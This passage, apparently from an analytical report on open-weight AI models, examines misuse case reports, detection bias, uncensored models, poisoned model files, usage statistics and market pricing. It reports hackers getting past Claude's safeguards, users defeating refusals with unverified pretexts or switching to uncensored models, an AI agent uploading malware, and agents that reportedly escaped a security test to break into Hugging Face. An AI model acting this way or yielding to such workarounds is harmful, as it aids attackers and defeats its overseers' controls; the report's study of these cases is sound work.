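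This serious campaign used an open-weight model, but it may not have resulted from the publication of the weights. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) names the tools as DeepSeek and "another commercial LLM", which suggests that the group may have bought access to DeepSeek's hosted service. If so, the group could have run the same campaign even if DeepSeek had kept the weights private.

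In a similar earlier case, hackers linked to the Russian state used malware that queried a language model while collecting a victim's documents (CrowdStrike, 2026). VPNCentral's *Threat Actors Use AI Tools for 30-Minute Domain Compromise in 2025* identifies the model as Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5, which the malware reached through Hugging Face. Hugging Face could in principle have monitored and blocked those requests. But it could offer the model only because Alibaba had published it, so open release did give the attackers an additional supplier in this case.

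The espionage group used ARTEX, an open-source program for testing computer security with AI agents, to direct DeepSeek. Other attackers have used ARTEX with Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Publishing that program is a separate decision from publishing a model's weights, but a count of attacks involving "open-source AI" can easily lump the two together.

### What threat reports can include

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI publish reports on criminals and state hackers who misuse their services. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, scams and biological misuse. Only one involved its most capable models, the Fable and Mythos classes. In that case, someone illicitly used a model's answers to train another model. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases and does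 not consider them typical, so readers can't use them to calculate how common any kind of misuse is.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) is broader, because it covers other companies' tools as well as Google's Gemini. According to Arghire's *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (2026), the tracker's November edition describes state-backed hackers and criminals increasingly adopting AI, including systems in which several agents work together.

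Even a developer that publishes weights and looks hard for misuse will mostly find it among customers of its hosted service. Security companies find some of the misuse that developers miss when they investigate break-ins. The table lists cases in which security companies or journalists named the models involved.

| Case | Open-weight models | Closed models | How investigators saw the models |
|---|---|---|---|
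| Argentine health care | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, Haiku 4.5 | Exposed server |
| Governments of Brazil and Colombia | DeepSeek Chat | Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 | Exposed server |
| Espionage against 200 organisations | DeepSeek | A second commercial model, not named | Exposed server |
| Mexican government | None reported | Claude, ChatGPT | Investigation by the security company Gambit |
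| Campaign by a Chinese-speaking hacker | DeepSeek | Claude Code, attempted | Investigation by Palo Alto Networks |

In the Mexican case, Claude at first resisted, but the hacker eventually got past its safeguards. Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems* adds that the hacker turned to ChatGPT when Claude caused problems or when he or she needed more information. Both models are closed, so the attacker did not need an open one.

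Cybersecurity Dive reported that the hacker in the last case tried to run an autonomous campaign with DeepSeek, then went back to working by hand and broke in that way. A database could reasonably list this as an attack involving an open model, even though the model may have added almost nothing.

CrowdStrike also reported that activity by "AI-enabled adversaries" had risen by 89%. The figure covers all models, open and closed, and depends on which groups analysts have caught using AI. It would rise if those groups attacked more often, if more groups started using AI, or if analysts became better at recognising AI use.

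### When a model refuses

Talos, Cisco's threat-intelligence team, examined the logs that AI programming tools leave on the computers criminals use. Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* describes a would-be fraudster building a chatbot to trick people out of cryptocurrency, a bulk-mail operation with tens of millions of contact records, and a novice who seemed to control nearly 2,000 hijacked televisions. Most of them got what they wanted from the models by giving simple, unverified reasons why they were entitled to it. Skilled users achieved far more than novices.

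In one case, a Spanish-speaking hacker asked an AI model for help attacking small applications inside the messaging service Telegram. The model refused. The hacker argued with it for a long time, then switched to an "uncensored" model, one without trained refusals, which did the work quickly. In at least one attack, the hacker's AI agent copied a database with records of over 1,300 users.

This is about as close as case reports come to showing what an unrestricted model adds, because the same person tried the same job with a model that refused and one that didn't. But it's only one person, and the first model might have complied eventually. A different closed model might have complied at once, as models did for many others in the logs. Talos doesn't specify whether the hacker ran the second model privately or rented it.

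The logs come mainly from tools that connect to cloud services, such as Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Gemini, so they include few people who used only local models, regardless of how many such people exist.

There is even less evidence on fraud. Victims usually cannot tell whether a message or voice came from a person or a model, or which model produced it. Talos saw one model draft a manipulative email campaign but could not see whether anyone sent the emails. Anthropic can count the accounts it has closed for scams, but it may never learn how much money their owners stole. None of these sources provides a total for losses from AI-assisted fraud that could be divided between open and closed models.

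### Thousands of models without refusals

Because misuse is hard to observe directly, journalists and researchers also count the tools that criminals could use. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) found that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models whose makers had used one popular technique to remove refusals, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026) counted more than 6,500 models in July 2026 across three labels used for models with refusals removed. Hugging Face removed one model that its maker had marketed for cyberattacks, but many others remained.

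AI Forensics reports that Hugging Face hosted over 2.9 million models that month, so the labelled ones made up about 0.2%. This percentage is a poor measure of use, because one altered model may have a million users and another none, and the same model often appears several times in different file formats.

The total also depends on the search method. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) had gathered 8,608 repositories (the folders that hold a model's files) by September 2025 in its search for models with altered safeguards. Both later counts were lower, but they relied on particular labels, so the difference does not mean that the number had fallen.

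A search for labels misses altered models whose makers don't advertise the alteration. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, tried to find these by mapping which models descended from which others and what data each was trained on. Starting from a few models and datasets that were already classified, it used machine learning to estimate which of the rest were uncensored. For example, it treated a model as suspect if its training data had been deliberately stripped of refusals. This method finds more models than a search for labels, but some of its inferences will be wrong.

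People also have lawful reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse. Safety researchers study such models, and novelists may want help with a violent scene. In *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, Forlini (2026) reports that Hugging Face used an open model to defend itself in July 2026. Counts of misuse don't include benefits like this.

Criminals may also download open models, and some sell access to chatbots that they say will answer any question. The seller may be running an altered open model or forwarding requests to a closed model with instructions that weaken its safeguards, so these services are as hard to classify as the face-swapping apps.

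### Infected model files

Criminals hide malware in some open model files, so people who download them can become victims. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models, or about 1.5 per million repositories, with 2,428 downloads in total.

The word "victims" in the title is too strong. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) gives separate download figures, and two of the models accounted for 1,946 of the total. Their uploader added the malware's trigger only on 26 November, the day before Düzgün published, so anyone who downloaded them earlier received the malware without the trigger. Some people may also have downloaded a file without opening it.

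All five models were supposedly uncensored, so people looking for a model without refusals were most at risk. Customers of a closed service face other dangers, but they don't have to open a stranger's model file. Düzgün's scan is unusual because it covered every public repository, so its denominator is known. It could still miss malware it wasn't designed to recognise, files on other sites, and files Hugging Face had already deleted.

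A closed model can help create this danger. In November 2026 the security company JFrog found an AI agent that was uploading infected files to Hugging Face and had accidentally published its own passwords. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that the agent ran on GPT-5.4. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the agent's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no real victims. The incident counts as "closed" if classified by the model used, but as "open" if classified by the platform and the people at risk.

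Some people who run open models accidentally leave them reachable from the internet, which lets strangers use their computers for free. Researchers can count these servers by scanning for them. The count measures poor security among people who host their own models, but it can't show whether anyone used an exposed model for a crime. It also misses every model behind a working firewall, including those run by careful criminals.

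### What incident databases record

The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, relies on submissions and human editors to collect reports of harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a similar monitor that uses AI to find and classify news reports. Neither appears to have a standard field for whether the model's weights were public.

The AI Incident Database and the OECD both cover accidents as well as misuse. The database records who developed and deployed the system and who was harmed, and annotators have classified some of its entries by whether the harm was intentional. The OECD mainly distinguishes incidents, where harm has happened, from hazards, where it plausibly could. This distinction doesn't depend on intent, so a deliberate fraud and a chatbot's dangerous medical advice can both be incidents.

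Some events are hard to classify at first. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described a break-in carried out from start to finish by an autonomous AI system. Anyone who entered it in a database that day would probably have called it a malicious attack. The system turned out to be OpenAI's agents, which had escaped from a security test, so the event looks more like an accident involving closed models.

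Single records can also represent very different amounts of harm. The OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026) summarises tests in which image-editing tools on Hugging Face produced fake nudes. The danger is real, but the entry is based on an investigation and includes no count of victims. A database may have one entry for that investigation, one for a single fraud and one for all of Grok's sexualised images.

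A researcher could still estimate open models' share of reported incidents by looking up each model named in the records and noting whether it was open. Suppose that, of 100 fraud records, 10 name an open model, 30 name a closed one and 60 name none. Open models would account for 25% of the records that name a model, but their share of all 100 could be anywhere from 10% to 70%, depending on how many of the other 60 involved an open model.

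Even if every incident record named the model involved, the records would cover only the incidents that someone noticed and reported. Newspapers also pay more attention to famous companies, so a mistake by ChatGPT is more likely to be recorded than the same mistake by an obscure derivative model.

### Twenty reports and three hundred

The number of reports depends on both the amount of misuse and the chance that someone notices it:

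reports = misuses × chance of detection

Suppose criminals misuse open models 1,000 times and closed models 1,000 times. Investigators notice 2% of the open cases, because most of them leave no record outside the criminal's computer. They notice 30% of the closed cases, with help from the developers' monitoring. The result is 20 reports about open models and 300 about closed ones. Closed models look 15 times as popular with criminals although the true numbers are equal. (These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.)

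Detection bias does not necessarily explain every gap in the reports, since criminals may really prefer closed models because these work better. The same 20 and 300 reports could come from any of the situations in this table.

| Open cases noticed | Closed cases noticed | Actual misuses of open models | Actual misuses of closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 30% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 10% | 200 | 3,000 |
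| 0.5% | 30% | 4,000 | 1,000 |

CrowdStrike's four groups are some evidence that hackers really do prefer closed models. Its analysts found more use of Claude than of DeepSeek, and they didn't depend on Anthropic to discover the misuse. Offenders who make child abuse imagery seem to have the opposite preference, possibly because older open image models are good enough for many of them, whereas a hacker gains a lot from a model that can finish a long attack. A correction factor from one kind of crime therefore can't be applied to another.

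Detection also changes over time. If a closed developer improves its monitoring, reports of misuse may rise even as misuse falls. Attackers who fear the monitoring may then switch to models they run privately and disappear from the records. The resulting drop in reports would look like a success for the developer's safeguards.

### Harm per use

A fair comparison would also have to allow for how much people use each kind of model. The rate is

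harm per use = harmful uses / all uses

Suppose, in the same example, that people made 100 million requests to closed models and 10 million to open ones. With 1,000 misuses each, the true rates are 10 per million for closed models and 100 per million for open ones. A researcher who divided reports by requests would get 3 per million for closed models and 2 per million for open ones. Open models would look safer, even though their true misuse rate is ten times as high.

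For open models, the total number of uses needed to calculate a misuse rate is also unknown. Nobody can count the requests that people make to models on their own computers, and downloads are a poor substitute. It's also unclear what should count as one use. An AI agent that makes 10,000 requests during one break-in could be counted as 10,000 uses, one for each request, or as a single operation.

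The developer of a closed model could publish a misuse rate for its own service, such as accounts banned for fraud per million active accounts. That rate would reflect enforcement as well as misuse, and there would be no open-model figure to compare it with. Nobody can currently state a rate of harm per use for open models, or the ratio between the rates for open and closed models. The case reports show at least that attackers have used both kinds in successful break-ins at government bodies, and that several of them used both in the same campaign.

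## Usage records: who adopts open models and for what

No one has a count of all uses of open models, so researchers rely on four partial records: downloads, derivative models, token share, and mentions in scientific papers. Chinese models have risen quickly in all four. Only token share and mentions in papers allow a comparison with closed models, because nobody can download a closed model or publish a modified copy of it.

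### Four ways to count users

| Measure | What it counts | What inflates it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads | Requests for a model's files | Automated software tests, repeated requests | Copies shared inside a company, downloads from other sites |
| Derivative models | Modified versions that people publish | Spam, many similar versions by one person | Modifications that people keep private |
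| Token share | Text that models process on one service | Models that reason at length, agents that run for hours, free trials | Private computers, customers who buy directly from a developer |
| Mentions in papers | Models that researchers name | Papers that discuss a model without using it | Companies that don't publish, unfinished work |

These measures weight the same user very differently. Suppose a hospital downloads a model once, adapts it to its own records and runs it all day for a year. It adds one download, no published derivatives and, because it runs the model on its own computers, nothing to any public count of tokens. A hobbyist who tries five models in an afternoon and uploads a variant of each adds five downloads and five derivatives.

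### Two histories of downloads

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed Hugging Face's download records from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads. The remaining 851,000 models had 2.2 billion downloads, or 97.6% of the total.

Old models still distorted the figures. For example, automated tests of the program vLLM download OPT-125M, a small model that hardly anyone uses. Longpre and colleagues therefore based many of their results only on downloads within a year of a model's creation. This removes much of the automated traffic, but also any real use after the first year.

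Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40 to 60% of open model downloads. Their share shrank after the release of Stable Diffusion, as thousands of volunteers published add-ons and variants. In the year to August 2025, models from Chinese organisations received more downloads than those from American organisations for the first time, with 17.1% of the total against 15.8%. Models from unaffiliated individuals received 33.8%, and those from international or online groups 23.8%.

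Many of those online groups repackage other developers' models. One of them, lmstudio-community, converts models into more efficient formats and received 16.4% of all downloads. Downloads of its version of Qwen count as lmstudio-community downloads, so the 17.1% figure understates the use of Chinese models.

Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 language models from prominent developers. By their count, Chinese models overtook American ones in downloads in late July 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones. Chinese models received about 62% of the downloads in the final twelve months.

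The gap between 17% and 62% comes mostly from what the researchers included. Longpre and colleagues counted image generators, speech models and uploads by individuals, none of which are in the other dataset. If we keep only the organisations they placed in China, the United States or Europe, China's share rises from 17.1% to about 45%. The two studies also cover different periods, and Lambert and Brand counted every request for a file, including repeated requests by the same user.

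Lambert and Brand stopped removing unusual spikes from their data after July 2025, just as China took the lead. Automated downloads mostly involve small models, and Alibaba publishes many of these, so some of China's later gains may not reflect real use. The report also gives total downloads as over 3 billion in one place and 2.04 billion in another, and the regional figures add up to the lower number. Because of these problems, I trust the direction of the trend more than its size.

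### Small models and popular parents

Alibaba's Qwen models account for most of the Chinese lead. They had 942 million downloads by March 2026, about twice as many as Meta's Llama. In February 2026, six small Qwen models received as many downloads as all the models of six other developers combined, including OpenAI, Nvidia and Mistral. DeepSeek leads among models with more than 250 billion parameters, with 47% of downloads.

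Download counts mainly reflect the use of small models. About three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Longpre and colleagues found that the median download in 2025, across all types of model, was of a model with 406 million parameters, fewer than the version of GPT-2 that OpenAI released in August 2019. A rise in downloads is therefore weak evidence about the use of large models like Kimi K3, which raise most of the security concerns.

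To compare models of different sizes and ages, Lambert and Brand calculate

score = *D* / *C*

where *D* is a model's downloads a given number of days after release, and *C* is the number that the tenth most downloaded model in its size class had at the same age. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored about 20 after 180 days. DeepSeek V3.2 and Z.ai's GLM 4.7 stayed below 1. So an American open model can still be extremely popular, and China's lead in total downloads is partly due to how many models its companies publish. The Qwen3 family alone has 66.

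Derivative models show which models people build on. Lambert and Brand identified them from a tag in which uploaders name the original model. They excluded models with five or fewer downloads and copies that only changed the file format, but some spam remained. Chinese models were the basis for 10% of new derivatives in November 2023 and 70% in February 2026. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%.

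All these figures classify models by the developer's country, so they don't show where the users are. They also don't show what users would have done without a particular release.

### From 20% to over 70% of tokens

Most public data on token usage comes from OpenRouter. For *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues collected OpenRouter's usage figures from the web and checked many of their findings against Microsoft Azure's records of business customers. Open models' share of all tokens stayed below 30% in 2025, even though they were much cheaper than closed models with similar test scores. The share rose until August and then fell. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) quotes a figure of 20% from a Mozilla report.

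Lambert and Brand found a Chinese share of 72.7% for January 2026, which doesn't contradict the figures above because it covers only that month's ten most popular open models and no closed models.

The figures can be put on the same basis with some assumptions. Suppose that open models processed 30% of all tokens on OpenRouter in January 2026, the top of the range that Demirer and colleagues found for 2025. Suppose also that Chinese models had the same share of less popular open models' tokens as they had among the top ten. Their share of all tokens would then be

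0.727 × 0.30 ≈ 0.22

or 22%. With Mozilla's figure of 20% for open models, it would be about 15%. A headline could therefore truthfully give the Chinese share as 73% or as roughly a fifth, depending on whether closed models are in the total.

Open models' own share can also exceed half if a ranking covers only the most popular models. Imagine a service on which open models process 30 of every 100 tokens. If the ten most popular models process 40 of the 100, and open models account for 24 of those 40, their share of the top ten is 60%. (These numbers are invented.)

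Shares also change quickly. Xiaomi released an open model in December 2025, and by January it had 27.2% of the tokens in Lambert and Brand's top-ten group. Meta's share of that group fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August because Llama had dropped out of the top ten, though some people were probably still using it. OpenRouter's traffic has also grown. It processed just over 100 trillion tokens in all of 2025, while OpenRouter (2026) reported more than 10 trillion a day in August 2026, so the older shares may not describe its current users.

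Researchers disagree about how far to trust OpenRouter's data. Longpre and colleagues decided against using it because it covers a limited selection of users and models and favours models that are not available through other services. Lambert and Brand argue that downloads and tokens show the same trends. Both measures show that Chinese models rose, but Qwen leads in downloads and DeepSeek led in tokens. OpenRouter's data also excludes companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, which makes open models look more popular than they are. It also excludes people who run open models on their own computers, which has the opposite effect, so the overall direction of the error is unknown.

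Token data gives some idea of what people use models for. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers mostly chose models close to the best available, while much weaker models dominated role-play and translation. Open models that trail the leaders can therefore attract many users. Among businesses that used several models, most sent over 90% of their requests to one, which suggests that they were trying out the others rather than relying on them.

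### Model choice in 157,000 papers

Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million scientific articles for the names of language models. Software then checked whether each name referred to a model, since a word like "solar" usually refers to energy. It also checked whether the researchers had used the model or only mentioned it, and its results on this second check matched the test labels 89% of the time. Dunivin removed statements disclosing that a chatbot had helped write the paper. After these steps, 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026 remained.

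Dunivin separated papers that used a single family of models, such as GPT or Qwen, from papers that used several. Single-family papers are better evidence of which models researchers choose, because a paper that compares ten models will probably include some open ones regardless. Among single-family papers, GPT's share fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2% in the first half of 2026. Open-weight families reached 44.0%, and 61% of the papers in that group used Chinese models, mostly Qwen. Llama's share of single-family papers fell from 12.0% in 2025 to 8.6%.

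Researchers in China account for much of this shift. After adjusting for date and field, Dunivin estimated that 37.1% of single-family papers with a first or last author at a Chinese institution used a Chinese open model in 2026, compared with 9.2% of papers with no apparent link to China. But papers from Chinese institutions were slightly less likely than the others to use open models from elsewhere (15.0% compared with 18.5%). Dunivin concluded that openness itself did not attract researchers in China to Chinese models, because it would have drawn them to Llama as well.

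That seems right about the difference between countries, but open models also gained users outside China. Among papers without a link to China, the two adjusted figures add up to 27.7% using an open family. The estimates for Chinese institutions are also less certain than they look, because Dunivin could find an author's country for only 39.5% of the 2026 papers that used only the Qwen family.

The study can't show whether these researchers needed the weights. It counts someone who queries Qwen through a hosted service as an open-model user, just like someone who retrains it. Dunivin also classified whole model families as open or closed, although Alibaba keeps some Qwen models private.

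### What researchers did with the weights

For *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reviewed over 500 papers that mentioned one of eight open model families, starting with the most cited. They found 258 papers, or 242 after removing duplicates, that used a model in a way that required its weights. The shares in the table add up to more than 100% because many papers used a model in more than one way.

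| Use | Share of papers | Possible through a closed service? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 67% | Partly | Teaching a model chemistry |
| Examining the model's internals | 27% | Barely | Finding which layers affect unsafe answers |
| Compression | 27% | No | Shrinking a model so that it needs less memory |
| Other modification | 16% | No | Strengthening a model's defences against users who try to bypass its refusals |
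| Continued pretraining, to add broad knowledge | 8% | No | Improving GPT-2's Spanish |
| Combining models | 8% | No | Joining an image model to a language model to draft X-ray reports |
| Testing hardware | 1% | No | Running Llama 3 on a phone |

For comparison, Miller and colleagues examined 129 papers that used GPT-4 or Claude 3. All of them relied on prompting, which means sending the model text or images and studying its answers. The researchers had to search separately for papers that involved fine-tuning a closed model, and found eight.

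The table doesn't show how common each use is in research generally. Miller and colleagues excluded papers that only prompted open models, so we can't tell from their sample how often users of open models need the weights. The sample also covers only models released by April 2024.

Of the 258 papers, 87% had at least one university author and half had an author at a company. About 65% had an author at an American organisation and 38% at a Chinese one. Universities may benefit most from open models because few can afford to train large ones, but their high share of the papers may also partly reflect that they publish more than companies do.

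### Impossible or only dearer

Most of this work would have been impossible with the closed services on sale at the time. OpenAI's fine-tuning service, for example, accepted at most 512 megabytes of training data by default, offered three training methods, and didn't let customers see how their training had changed the model. OpenAI lowered the limit from one gigabyte while Miller and colleagues were working on their study, which shows how a company's decision can disrupt research. Researchers who fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to plan a car's movements couldn't measure how fast the model itself ran, so they didn't know if it was quick enough for real driving.

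However, developers chose these limits. A company could let approved researchers inspect a model's internals or run their own training methods on its servers without publishing the weights. Miller and colleagues think companies don't offer this access partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. If open release is compared with a closed service that gives much deeper access, publishing the weights adds less to research than the table suggests.

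Researchers can also train their own models, as O'Brien and colleagues did to test the filtering of biology texts. Forty-nine of the 258 papers relied on GPT-2, and many universities could now train a model of that size. Without open weights, that kind of work would mainly cost more. Few universities could train a model close in size to the largest Llama models, so they usually couldn't afford to do research on models that large without open weights.

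Some of the research exists only because open models do. Outsiders compress models so that people can run them on cheaper computers, and these researchers would have much less reason to do so if every developer kept its weights private. It is reasonable to count this research as a benefit, but its value depends on the value of the open models.

For researchers who only prompt a model, a closed one will often work just as well. Open weights may still save them money, keep confidential data on site or let others repeat the experiment years later. Nobody knows how many of Dunivin's papers involve only prompting. Someone could estimate the number by taking a random sample and checking, as Miller and colleagues did, whether each use required the weights.

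### Safety research with and without weights

CSET's categories describe what researchers did to a model rather than why, so they don't show how much of the work concerned safety. In one of several examples that did, a team changed individual layers of a model and found that even small edits could lead to unsafe answers about biotechnology and other subjects. Another team used access to a model's internals to design images that controlled its output more than 80% of the time. Researchers in Singapore identified layers that help a model refuse harmful requests and edited them to strengthen its defences, though someone with the same access could try to weaken those layers instead.

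Prompting and limited fine-tuning have also produced important safety results. Researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to show that a handful of harmful training examples could undermine GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. Another team found by prompting alone that models tend to be overconfident in their answers. Closed models are also usually the most capable, which is an advantage for safety research. A defence that works on Llama 2 might fail on a stronger model, and outsiders need access to that model to check.

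Work on a model's internals is therefore the strongest case for open weights in safety research. Prompting studies add little to that case, and fine-tuning studies fall in between, depending on how much freedom the closed service gives researchers.

### One platform and its prospective owner

Much of this evidence comes from Hugging Face. The site publishes each model's download count only for the past 30 days, so Longpre and colleagues, four of whom worked there, used its internal records. Lambert and Brand also got their earlier data from the company and have collected their own daily figures since July 2025. Miller and colleagues used the site's rankings to choose which models to study. The counts of deepfake add-ons and models that don't refuse requests also depend heavily on what people upload there.

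Hugging Face's figures don't include downloads from ModelScope, a similar platform where many Chinese users download models. According to the Open Source Initiative, about 200 models account for nearly half of Hugging Face downloads, so a change in how the site counts a few popular models could noticeably alter the overall figures.

In September, *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had agreed to buy Hugging Face and promised to keep the platform open. In late October, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) reported that the US Justice Department was asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI. The sale had not closed by 4 December, but Nvidia still expected to complete it in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *Nvidia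 Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal*, 2026).

Nvidia also publishes open models, which were downloaded 30.7 million times between August 2025 and March 2026, according to Lambert and Brand. If the sale goes through, Nvidia will own the records that researchers use to compare its models with its competitors' models, and will decide who sees the unpublished records. OpenRouter also announced in August 2026 that it was joining the payments company Stripe. Counts of models in scientific papers don't depend on either platform, but they lag behind actual use because research takes time to publish.

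## Market data: prices, savings and competition

Open models process a sizeable share of the text on the OpenRouter marketplace but earn little of the revenue because their prices are low. Economists have used OpenRouter's price records to estimate how much buyers could save with open models. It is harder to establish whether open releases also make closed developers charge less.

### Several sellers of the same model

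The developer of a closed model decides who may sell it. In 2025, OpenRouter's customers could get GPT-5 only from OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. Open models can have many competing sellers. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, counted 16 companies selling DeepSeek-V3. A seller that charges much more than its costs should lose customers to a cheaper one, which pushes the price towards the cost of running the model. Open models also give customers an alternative to closed ones, whose developers can respond by cutting prices or improving their models.

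Demirer and colleagues found that 27 companies had hosted models on OpenRouter by November 2024 and 90 by December 2025. Hosts of open models changed their prices in 5.5% of weeks, compared with 1.8% for closed models.

Competition has not brought every price down to cost. In late 2025, 137 open models on OpenRouter had only one host, and 14 had at least ten. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) examined 43 open models sold by both the developer and at least two other companies. The developer typically charged 3.7 times as much as the cheapest host. Some buyers seem willing to pay extra for speed, reliability or a familiar seller.

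### Four per cent of the revenue

Nagle and Yue collected daily prices and token counts from OpenRouter from May to September 2025. They used the lowest price when several hosts sold the same model. They added test scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates models, and LM Arena, a site where people choose between two anonymous answers.

Open models processed 20.7% of the tokens, at an average price just under 16% of the closed models' average. These two figures are enough to approximate their share of revenue:

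(0.207 × 0.157) / (0.207 × 0.157 + 0.793) ≈ 0.039

The full data gave 4.2%, which leaves closed models with about 96%.

Weaker performance explains only part of the low use of open models. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the open models people used scored about 90% as high as the closed ones. Some open models were both better and cheaper. Alibaba's Qwen3 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on tests of science and programming and cost $0.18 per million tokens instead of $2.00, yet GPT-4.1 was used far more. In most of Nagle and Yue's regressions, open models were used 63 to 88% less than closed models with similar prices and scores.

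That gap may have more to do with who makes the models than with whether they are open. Zhang and colleagues also adjusted for the developer, to avoid comparing, for example, a little-known company's open model with one from OpenAI. With this adjustment, they found no statistically clear disadvantage for open models, although their estimate is imprecise.

### How the savings reach 24.8 billion dollars

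Nagle and Yue estimated the savings that buyers were missing from June to August 2025. For each closed model in each week, they looked for an open model that cost less and scored higher on a given test. If they found one, they calculated what buyers would have paid if they had used it for all of the closed model's tokens. If several qualified, they chose the one with the highest score, the lowest price or the best ratio of the two. They did this for each of four tests.

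Buyers had spent about $49 million on OpenRouter in those 14 weeks. The switches would have saved 57 to 80% of that, with a median of 70.6%. Nagle and Yue then applied the median to the whole market for access to language models through programming interfaces:

$35.1 billion × 0.706 ≈ $24.8 billion

The market size comes from a survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures. Nagle and Yue treated its figure of roughly $8.6 billion as spending in the first half of 2025 and projected rapid growth for the rest of the year. Two other methods, based on Google's token counts and OpenAI's revenue, produced larger market estimates and raised the top of Nagle and Yue's range to $48.3 billion.

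The $35.1 billion figure may be much too high. Demirer and colleagues cite the same survey for spending figures of $3.5 billion in early 2025 and $8.4 billion around the middle of the year. Those look like annual rates, not six-month totals. If they are, and spending kept growing at the same pace, buyers spent about $9.5 billion in 2025 and missed about $6.7 billion in savings.

An even more important assumption is that test scores capture everything buyers want from a model. A company may also care about reliability, legal accountability or whether its existing software will work with the new model. As a hypothetical example, if the higher-scoring open model suited only half of the spending that Nagle and Yue moved to it, the savings would be half as large.

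| Assumptions | Market in 2025 | Spending saved | Missed savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagle and Yue's preferred figures | $35.1 billion | 70.6% | $24.8 billion |
| Open models suit half of the spending moved | $35.1 billion | 35.3% | $12.4 billion |
| The survey figures are annual rates | $9.5 billion | 70.6% | $6.7 billion |
| Both changes | $9.5 billion | 35.3% | $3.4 billion |

The calculation also treats OpenRouter, which handles roughly 1% of the market or less, as representative of the economy. Nagle and Yue argue that its customers are unusually willing to try different models, so other buyers would be missing even larger savings. But large companies can negotiate discounts on closed models, which would leave them less to save. The calculation further assumes that switching costs nothing and that both models need the same number of tokens. If an open model needs three times as many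 tokens as a closed one for the same task, it costs three times as much as a comparison of per-token prices suggests.

Even a perfect estimate of missed savings would not measure the effect of open release because, as Nagle and Yue note, buyers could get some of those savings by switching to newer, cheaper closed models. They also calculated what would have happened if users of open models had switched to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. Total spending would have risen by only 1.0 to 3.5%, or $350 million to $1.23 billion a year assuming the larger market size.

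The reverse calculation is closer to the right comparison, which is with a world without open models, but it assumes that closed developers would charge the same prices in that world. If competition from open models keeps those prices down, buyers save more than the calculation shows, including buyers who never use an open model.

### What makes buyers switch

Demirer and colleagues estimated how buyers respond to price by comparing hosts of the same open model, which keeps the model's quality constant. When a host raised its price by 1%, it processed about 1.1% fewer tokens. A host that cut its price by 10% would process about 12% more tokens and earn roughly the same revenue. Some of this response comes from OpenRouter's software, which automatically sends many requests to cheaper hosts. The comparison also can't measure how many customers would leave a closed model for a cheaper open one.

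Capability seems to strongly affect which models people use. Zhang and colleagues placed models on a single capability scale based on many tests. An advantage of one standard deviation, a measure of how widely models differ, multiplied a model's share of use by about 15. To get the same increase through price alone, a seller would have to charge 75% to 98% less, depending on which of the study's estimates of price sensitivity is right. This helps explain how closed models can cost six times as much and still dominate.

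Open models' share of tokens rose until August 2025 and then fell, but the size of the peak is uncertain. In their analysis of market shares, Demirer and colleagues put the peak at 45%, with shares of about 25% in January and December. This contradicts their introduction, which gives a figure below 30%. Nagle and Yue also found a share of no more than about 30% that summer.

Demirer and colleagues link the rise to better open models and the fall to Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap closed model for programming that xAI released in late August. The timing fits, but other things changed in those months. If this explanation is right, open models can lose customers quickly when a closed developer also offers a low price.

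A successful new model does not always take customers from its rivals. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost token for token, with little visible effect on the use of other companies' models. Google's cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash seemed mostly to add new use. A cheap open model could likewise attract work that nobody would have paid to run on a closed model, which would benefit users without pushing down the prices of closed models much.

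### A falling concentration index

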